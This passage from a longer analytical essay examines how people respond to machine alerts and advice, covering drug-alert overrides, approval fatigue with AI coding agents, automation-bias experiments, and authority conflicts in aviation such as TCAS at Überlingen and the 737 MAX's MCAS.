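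An override is unjustified if the alert applies to the patient and the risk of the prescription outweighs its benefit. Counting such cases requires someone with clinical knowledge to review individual records, which is much more work than calculating an override rate.

Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts. The 2025 review describes a large academic medical centre whose doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. If the redesign kept all the significant alerts, about four of the remaining 12 per admission would matter, compared with four in 48 before. But better acceptance does not show that it kept them, because doctors would be happier with fewer alerts even if some useful ones were lost.

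Another approach is to vary how forcefully alerts intervene. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often three levels of alert intercepted a questionable prescription at one hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

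These rates partly reflect how hard each alert level is to ignore, so they don't show that doctors agreed with the mandatory alerts. The reminders made up 42% of all alerts but only about 1% of interceptions, so a hospital that wanted fewer alerts could remove most of the reminders and lose very few interceptions. The study recommends keeping reminders for low-risk problems because they interrupt work less.

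### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, have recently created a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of these requests. Like override rates, that figure proves little by itself, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

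In a more informative test, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's results. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain this fall, but the testers missed about 83% even in the early period. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything. Anthropic used its comparison to justify making automatic checks the default for most subscribers, so independent tests would be useful.

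## Why people accept wrong advice and miss what the machine misses

A person who approves almost every command from an AI agent complies too much with a machine that is usually right. A nurse who no longer responds to alarms that are often false makes the opposite mistake. Psychologists have studied excessive compliance since the early 1990s, at first mostly in aviation.

### A poor route around a storm

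Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots change the routes of simulated flights because of the weather. The pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, worked from a map that showed the weather now and the forecast for an hour ahead. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

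- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- The constraints version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version did all this and also suggested a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem.

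In one of the four cases, the computer suggested a poor route because it treated the forecast as certain. Pilots know that storms stray from their forecasts. In an earlier case, a pilot sketching a route to the south remarked that the storm might move further south than predicted, and left more room for it. Layton and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots who saw a finished route at the start would fail to use this knowledge.

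*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* tested three designs on 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. One design led four times as many pilots as another to accept a poor route, although every design left the decision to the pilot. With only ten pilots per design, that difference comes down to a few pilots. But the paper also reports an effect of showing the computer's suggestion early in a person's own work on the problem.

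### The same events with and without an aid

Layton's pilots all had a computer to help them, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with an aid to people without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, which made 100 events in all.

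Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a glance at the instruments would have exposed every error. The average numbers of correct responses were:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
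|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the total, since students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow. On the silent events, Skitka counted any response as a success, even a wrong one.)

Students with the aid missed about two-fifths of the events that the aid missed, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

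The abstract of the published paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the disparity as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Both are right about the 12 events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid did better. Which comparison matters depends on how serious the errors are, since an airline would not accept a missed engine fire in exchange for ten more radio calls made on time.

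The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Skitka asked about this after the task, so some students may have said it to explain their mistakes.

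### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use two terms for this behaviour. Complacency means checking a machine less often than its failures warrant. A nurse who stops looking at an infusion pump because it has run well for a month is complacent, even if the pump never fails. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it is seen in the decisions people make. A doctor who signs a wrong dose because the software recommended it shows automation bias. Either can lead to an omission error.

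Complacency is hard to prove from a missed failure alone. Checking a machine every ten seconds makes no sense if it fails once a year, and a person who checks it at a reasonable rate will still miss some failures. Researchers therefore need to record how often people look and compare this with how often they should look.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. One mechanism is that people move their attention to other work. Complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, as the joystick and the gauges did for Skitka's students. But if those students had given the joystick the attention that the aid freed, their tracking should have improved, and it did not measurably improve.

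People may also check less of the evidence before they act, or check all of it and still defer to the machine. They can also look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits and found that, when describing their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been present. Pilots' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of what they checked.

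These explanations call for different remedies. Putting the relevant gauge beside the recommendation helps a person who would otherwise not look at it, but does little for one who looks and still defers to the recommendation. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong commands did more harm than wrong reports of where the ice was. Incomplete checking may also explain this difference, since a command is harder to check.

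### How good advice has to be

Suppose that a person working alone is right 80% of the time. With advice, the same person is right 95% of the time when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. (These figures are invented.) If r is the share of advice that is right, the person's accuracy with advice is

r × 95% + (1 − r) × 40%

Advice that is right 90% of the time raises accuracy to 89.5%. Advice that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 73%, so the person would do better without it. The break-even point is where accuracy with advice equals 80%:

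r = (80 − 40)/(95 − 40) ≈ 73%

This break-even point is close to the 70% rule of thumb that Wickens and Dixon derived from experiments, but only because of the figures chosen. If wrong advice lowered the person's accuracy to 20%, the advice would have to be right 80% of the time to break even. If it lowered accuracy only to 60%, the advice would have to be right 57% of the time. A more skilled person needs better advice. Someone who is right 90% of the time alone, and otherwise responds to advice in the same way, gains nothing until the advice is right 91% of the time.

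If the advice is right 90% of the time, a machine acting by itself would be slightly more accurate than the person it advises, who is right 89.5% of the time. The person avoids 40% of the machine's errors, which adds 4 percentage points, but goes wrong in 5% of the cases where the machine is right, which subtracts 4.5. If the advice is right only 80% of the time, the person and machine together reach 84%, which is better than either alone. With these figures, giving the person final authority improves on the machine's accuracy only if the advice is right less than about 89% of the time.

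Skitka's students were correct 88.7% of the time, almost the same as their aid's 88%. The aid raised their accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. At those rates, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have lowered their overall accuracy. This assumes the students would have followed a worse aid just as readily, which is unlikely.

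In the invented example, the person alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is right. In practice, people and machines often get the same hard cases wrong. If the person alone would be right in only half of the cases the machine gets wrong, wrong advice that lowers this to 40% reduces accuracy in those cases by 10 percentage points instead of 40, and even mediocre advice can be worth having. Advice helps least when the machine fails on cases that people find easy.

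### Pathologists and annotators with AI advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a task they do routinely. Two weeks later they repeated it with an AI's estimate on the screen. The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells in the sample.

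In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), a specialist who had been on the right side of the 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a wrong judgment. Overall, these changes made decisions about sequencing slightly worse, even though the estimates came closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when the specialists had ten seconds. Average error can fall while decisions get worse because a large improvement, such as from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40%, may not cross the threshold, while a slip from 26% to 24% does and reverses the decision.

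The time limit did not make overturned judgments more common; there were 19 in each condition. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but the errors varied widely and the samples were small. Specialists with more years of experience relied less on the AI.

The 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including those in which the AI was right and no such error was possible. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the specialist had been right. But estimates of this kind vary a good deal, and nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 may be changes of mind that the AI did not cause.

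Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to accept or reject. The researchers had written these figures to control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

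Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules about which emissions to count, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. Most people could find mistakes that were visible in the table, but not mistakes that required understanding what the table meant. When the AI's figure was correct but recognising this took knowledge of emissions accounting, only 21% of answers were right. The same gap in knowledge led people to accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

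Among participants who had answered a survey about AI at least a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The AI was wrong in four of the seven scored tables, which gave sceptical participants an advantage. If the AI were wrong only once in a hundred times, unnecessary rejections would affect accuracy far more, and the sceptics might well be less accurate than the others.

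### Rejecting good advice

A person who distrusts all advice will never accept a machine's wrong advice, but will also gain nothing from its correct advice. If doubt lowers accuracy with correct advice from 95% to 85% in the invented example, advice that is right 90% of the time raises the person's overall accuracy only from 80% to 80.5%.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both errors in soldiers. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

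In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups seemed far more likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more willing to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The figures for rejection are probably much too high. The paper says they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it counts 516 such trials for the cadets, and the design would produce only about 524 easy trials with AI advice, whether or not the advice contradicted them. The count therefore seems to include people who already agreed with correct advice and had nothing to change. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 trials, the 229 "rejections" would make up almost nine in ten of that half. Since the cadets had been right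 77% of the time during practice, most of the 229 were probably correct first answers. The experiment can't show which error is more common.

The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more convincing, but also needs care. The public had been right only 52% of the time during practice, when guessing would give 50%, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to defer. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and other characteristics. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets also knew more about AI.

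Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as accepting its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had trusted a wrong classification.

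### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, so that they have to look at the evidence themselves and any disagreement with the machine is visible. But Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that the person and the machine still analyse the case separately. The person then has to make sense of the machine's answer while anchored to their own earlier one. The aircraft experiment had this design, and people still followed some wrong advice.

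Deciding first also takes time, and it may make people cling to a wrong first answer. Suppose that in the invented example, deciding first raises accuracy with wrong advice from 40% to 60% but lowers accuracy with correct advice from 95% to 90%. If the advice is right 60% of the time, overall accuracy rises from 73% to 78%. If it is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87%. With these numbers, deciding first improves accuracy only when the advice is right less than 80% of the time.

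Holmberg and colleagues report that explaining a recommendation can increase over-reliance, even though explanations should in theory help people tell good advice from bad. The reason they give is that the explanation persuades people whether or not the recommendation is right. They are more hopeful about systems that ask the person questions, or that present evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one, but their paper includes no experiment of its own.

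*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found contradictory results across the field. Showing people evidence against a recommendation made them consider it for longer in some studies but only added to their workload in others. Overloaded people may accept everything the machine recommends or stop using it. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions partly to studies that leave out real users and real tasks. Specialists who can read the raw data, for example, need explanations of individual recommendations less and are more interested in how the system works overall. An explanation seems most likely to help if checking it is quicker than doing the task. In the emissions experiment, highlighting the cell that a figure came from would immediately expose a wrong year, but not a misunderstood rule.

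If advice comes with a stated confidence level, people can save their doubts for the weaker advice. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other and heeding the label could not improve the cadets' answers. Stated confidence helps only if it matches how often the advice is right, as the alarm levels in the simulated chemical plant did, and a confident label on wrong advice does harm.

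The evidence on whether accountability helps is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots they would have to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the fact, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, which had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, or the task too hard for extra effort to matter.

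Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of making disagreement more work, by requiring half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. These participants let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Having to supply the right answer seems to discourage justified objections as well as careless ones. The requirement may therefore be useful when the machine is usually right, but harmful when a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction.

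A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies at once on 144 students. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. In training, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, another learned that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

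The second crew member made no difference, although the co-pilots were also busy with multiplication problems. The "Verify" prompt made no difference either, and people can easily stop noticing a prompt that appears every time. Students who learned about the two errors followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A warning can apparently make people question an instruction, but it doesn't help them notice something nobody has pointed out. Skitka counted only these errors, so the experiment can't show whether the warned students also rejected more correct instructions.

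Letting people experience failures should work better than telling them about failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An instructor can add failures to a simulator, though nobody should make a working system less reliable to keep its users alert. Including errors may not be enough. In the emissions experiment, participants whose first three figures were all wrong caught no more of the later errors than those whose first three were correct. They had to spot the early errors themselves, and those who did not had no reason to become suspicious. An instructor would therefore have to reveal each failure and show how the trainee could have caught it.

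Such training may teach people to distrust the machine too much. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even though it was more accurate than they were. If a system fails once a year and an instructor shows trainees ten failures in an afternoon, the instructor also has to tell them how rare those failures are.

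## When operator and machine disagree: aircraft and trains

A flight crew that has to choose between the machine and its own judgment may have ten seconds, and a train driver may have two. Designers of aircraft and railways therefore have to decide in advance whether the operator or the machine prevails, and they have done so in several ways, sometimes for the same hazard.

### Hard and soft flight limits

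In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore do less than the pilot commands. Airbus uses this to impose hard limits under "normal law", the rules its computers follow when everything is working. Boeing's soft limits make the controls heavier and set off warnings as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe range. Airways magazine calls Boeing's approach "command, don't constrain".

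| | Airbus normal law | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | at most 67° | control wheel resists beyond about 35° |
| Pitch | at most 30° up or 15° down | no fixed limit |
| Load factor, flaps up | between −1 and 2.5 g | no fixed limit, but the column gets heavier |
| Stall | computers keep the wing just short of it | column gets heavier and shakes |

Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. In a steady level turn it equals 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so it reaches 2.5 g at about 66 degrees, close to the Airbus bank limit.

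Hard limits are most useful when a pilot must pull up suddenly to avoid a mountain. In an aircraft with conventional controls, the pilot must raise the nose at about three degrees per second and then hold it at the edge of a stall, using the shaking of the control column as a guide. In a fly-by-wire Airbus, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and the computers control the rest of the manoeuvre. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the American pilots' union, quotes the investigators of the Cali crash, who calculated that if the crew had held the best angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been 300 feet above the point where it first hit the mountain. The aircraft, a Boeing 757, had conventional controls, and Rogers grants that fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

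He himself argues for an override. Regulations require an airliner's structure to bear 1.5 times its 2.5 g limit, or about 3.75 g, before it fails. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 350 knots loses about 280 metres of height if it pulls out at 2.5 g, but only about 160 at 3.75 g (assuming constant speed). If the ground is 200 metres below, a pilot would rather risk damaging the aircraft than hit the ground. Aviation Today (1999) notes that a Boeing pilot can pull 5 g if that seems necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

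In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and dived towards the Pacific. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which damaged the tail, and everyone survived. A hard load limit would have made that recovery much less likely, but a hard bank limit might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over, so both supporters and opponents of hard limits can cite the case.

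Rogers and his colleagues compared the two designs by flying terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage in raw performance, but pilots reached the target manoeuvre sooner and more consistently in the Airbus. The evaluation team still preferred soft limits because designers cannot foresee every emergency, though Rogers calls this a subjective judgment. He recommended hard limits with a button to release them, so that pilots could pull up as quickly and consistently as in the Airbus but still exceed the limits as a last resort, as in the Boeing. Airbus may have had little choice but to use hard limits, since unpublished research suggested that rising resistance works poorly on a small sidestick.

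The tests also revealed a problem with trust, since a hard limit is of little use to a pilot who is afraid to rely on it. No American airline that flew these Airbuses was teaching crews to pull the stick fully back, because none thought it prudent.

Accident data do not show which philosophy is safer. Few accidents depend on whether the pilot could have pulled a slightly higher load factor. Lift grows with the square of speed, and pilots fly the approach at roughly 1.3 times the stalling speed, so the most they can pull there is about 1.7 g, well below either maker's limit. The fleets also differ in age, routes and operators, which would hide a small effect. One industry safety programme, SKYbrary's *SE040*, calls for new designs to protect against stalls and excessive bank with "hard or soft limits".

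Several well-known accidents instead involved computers that registered the aircraft's state incorrectly. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and aquaplaned. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when it detected weight on both main wheels, and there was too little. Rogers describes how the crew could not slow the aircraft until it settled, by which time it could not stop on the runway. The lockout exists because reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft, but the designers had not anticipated this landing. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 in level cruise pitched down violently twice because one of its computers was sending false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. More than 100 people were hurt, and at first the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

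Airbus flight computers turn off some of their protections when they lose reliable data. The Air France A330 that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 had lost its stall protection after ice blocked its speed sensors. Hard limits can therefore disappear just as the crew's workload jumps, and pilots used to those limits have to notice that they are gone.

### How TCAS reaches a command

When airliners might collide, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues a command to the pilots but does not move the controls. It works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio interrogation to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before its reply, and the closing speed from successive distances.

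Dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed gives the time to closest approach. Two jets flying head-on at 240 metres per second each have a closing speed of 480 metres per second, so at a distance of 16.8 kilometres they are 35 seconds apart. This measure fails for an aircraft that approaches slowly. If it is 500 metres away and closing at 5 metres per second, the calculation gives 100 seconds, but a slight turn could cause a collision much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a minimum distance.

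Slides the FAA presented in 2024 give the thresholds for the two alerts. A traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, or within 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles. A voice says "Traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. A resolution advisory comes at 15 to 35 seconds, or within 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles, and tells the crew how to change their vertical path. Both alerts also require the aircraft to be close in height or converging.

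The computer chooses the direction, up or down, that it projects would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units exchange choices by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

A climb command requires a rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The standard assumption is that the pilot starts within five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g, reaching that rate 3.1 seconds later. With 25 seconds to go, a pilot in level flight who does this gains about 460 feet, while one who starts after ten seconds gains about 340. If the other crew descends equally promptly, the vertical separation increases by more than 900 feet. If both aircraft move in the same direction at the same rate, it does not increase.

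### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying over southern Germany at the same height on crossing paths. A single Swiss controller was handling them. He did not tell the Tupolev's crew to descend until 43 seconds before impact, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

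Both crews descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend and did not tell him about the command. The 757's crew followed their TCAS command to descend and reported it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators faulted every party except the 757's crew. The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

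The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for their choice. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. A controller who could see both aircraft on radar may also have seemed a better authority than a device in the cockpit. The investigators listed ambiguous TCAS procedures and failings in the Swiss control service among the causes. A similar conflict had occurred in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. It narrowly missed a DC-10 from the same airline that was also descending.

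The controller is at a disadvantage in the last minute before a possible collision. SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar. The controller also has to notice the conflict, work out a solution and transmit it on a busy radio channel. He cannot see what TCAS has told each crew unless they report it or his centre has equipment to display it. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision if neither aircraft had carried TCAS.

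### An advisory that pilots must follow

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow a TCAS command at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) traces the rule to crews' inconsistent reactions to alerts.

TCAS is designed to advise the crew, but procedure makes its advice close to an order. The German investigators called it "a semi-automatic system" and, as FlightGlobal reports, insisted that the only permitted procedure after a command is to follow it. The crew keep final authority in the narrow sense that they can still refuse, for example if a descent would take them into a hillside. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation adds that a crew who do not respond take responsibility for keeping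 the aircraft apart.

This strictness makes sense because the command is one of a coordinated pair. A pilot who overrides "climb" may descend towards another aircraft whose crew have been told to descend because the first pilot was expected to climb. Even a pilot with good judgment does harm here by being unpredictable. A doctor who overrides a drug alert, by contrast, affects one patient, and the software does nothing else on the assumption that the doctor complied.

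Crews must follow the controller's instructions until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, and must then follow the advisory until the conflict ends. *ACAS Bulletin 22* stresses the first rule after several cases in which pilots ignored the controller because of a traffic advisory or something they saw on the TCAS display. Some manuals were unclear about the second rule, and *ACAS II*, a bulletin from the European regulator EASA, warns that crews might read them as permission to disregard a resolution advisory once they have the other aircraft in sight.

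According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 of the software also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", which makes it clearer that the crew should reduce their climb or descent. The new version is better at reversing a command when two aircraft are climbing or descending together, as happened at Überlingen.

### How often crews comply

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least eight seconds and assessed pilots' compliance by two methods. The strict method checks whether the aircraft had reached the commanded vertical rate. The other allows for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration,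 so it also credits crews who are still approaching that rate.

| Correct response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Method allowing for reaction time | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The strict figure at eight seconds understates pilots' compliance, because even the standard response takes 8.1 seconds to reach the commanded rate from level flight. By the more lenient method, another 31.4% of crews were moving the right way at eight seconds but too gently, which leaves about one in seven who did nothing, responded too strongly or went the wrong way. Crews responded worst to commands to climb or descend. By either method, no more than a third of these responses were correct, though by the lenient one only about 5% were in the opposite direction. Radar data are coarse, and Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method counts too many responses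 as opposite.

Pilots themselves report a lower rate of non-compliance. In a survey by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and the airline association IATA, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported not following 15% of commands. The main reason, in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. But they may have been looking at the wrong one, and even the right one could have been about to manoeuvre in response to its own command. The survey and the radar study measure different things, since a pilot who climbs too gently will probably remember having complied.

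Some TCAS commands look unnecessary from the cockpit. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that 65% of the commands in the European study were instructions to level off. TCAS projects the aircraft's present climb without accounting for the autopilot, which will level the aircraft off 1,000 feet below the other one. A crew who know this may see little reason to hurry, much like controllers who can explain a conflict alert. Airbus now has a function that automatically slows the climb when TCAS issues a traffic advisory near the target height, which prevents many of these commands.

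Some aircraft have an autopilot that can fly a TCAS collision-avoidance command. The crew can leave the autopilot on and watch it climb or descend, follow its guidance by hand, or revert to the ordinary procedure at any time. SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* says that the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds and aims slightly beyond the commanded rate so that the crew can see it is complying. In a 2011 trial described by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the automatic response cut the delay to four seconds at most. By September 2021, about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s were using the function.

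Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of cases. This suggests that pilots accept the function, though Airbus reports neither the number of commands nor the resulting separation. Since the rules already tell the crew what to do, the function takes away little of their discretion. It mainly prevents late or weak responses, and pilots can still override it in the rare case that the command is wrong.

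None of this helps if TCAS is not giving commands. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights (0.6%) with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only. They believe this was mostly because crews had selected the wrong mode. The traffic display still looks normal in this mode, so the crew may not notice. TCAS was not operating on a further 1.4% of flights.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

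The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tend to lift the nose. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the wing met the air at too high an angle, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without seeking the pilots' approval or alerting them.

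MCAS took its readings from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft then dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

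The crew could override MCAS with two switches on the centre console that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had to recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency with its own checklist. This was harder because MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped and moved it again, while a typical runaway moves it continuously. The faulty sensor also triggered the stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator test that a congressional committee later made public, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

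The day before the accident, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and regained control by using the cutout switches. A third pilot was in the cockpit with them. The override could work, but it depended on someone having enough attention to spare to diagnose the fault.

After the accident, Boeing reminded airlines of the switches. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the crew used them within a few minutes of takeoff. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still near takeoff thrust, so the force of the air made the hand wheel too stiff to turn. The crew switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. American investigators argued that the crew could have recovered if they had controlled their speed. Even if that is true, the override worked only as part of a longer procedure,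 which the crew had to perform with the stall warning shaking the column.

Both crews formally had final authority throughout. MCAS was powerful because it activated repeatedly, although it was neither a hard limit nor advice. In the redesign that American regulators approved in November 2020, the software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilot can always overcome its movement of the stabiliser by pulling on the column. This last change matters most for final authority, because a pilot who doesn't know what is wrong will pull back anyway. Pilots now also learn about MCAS and practise in a simulator.

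### Auto-GCAS and the last moment

Rogers had warned of this kind of danger in 1999, when Airbus was considering having the aircraft that became the A380 pull up automatically after a terrain warning. He called it "unconscionable" to let a machine take control on a possibly false warning without a pilot override. He had received terrain warnings at high altitude in a holding pattern, where the radar altimeter may pick up another aircraft below. A sudden climb there could cause a collision.

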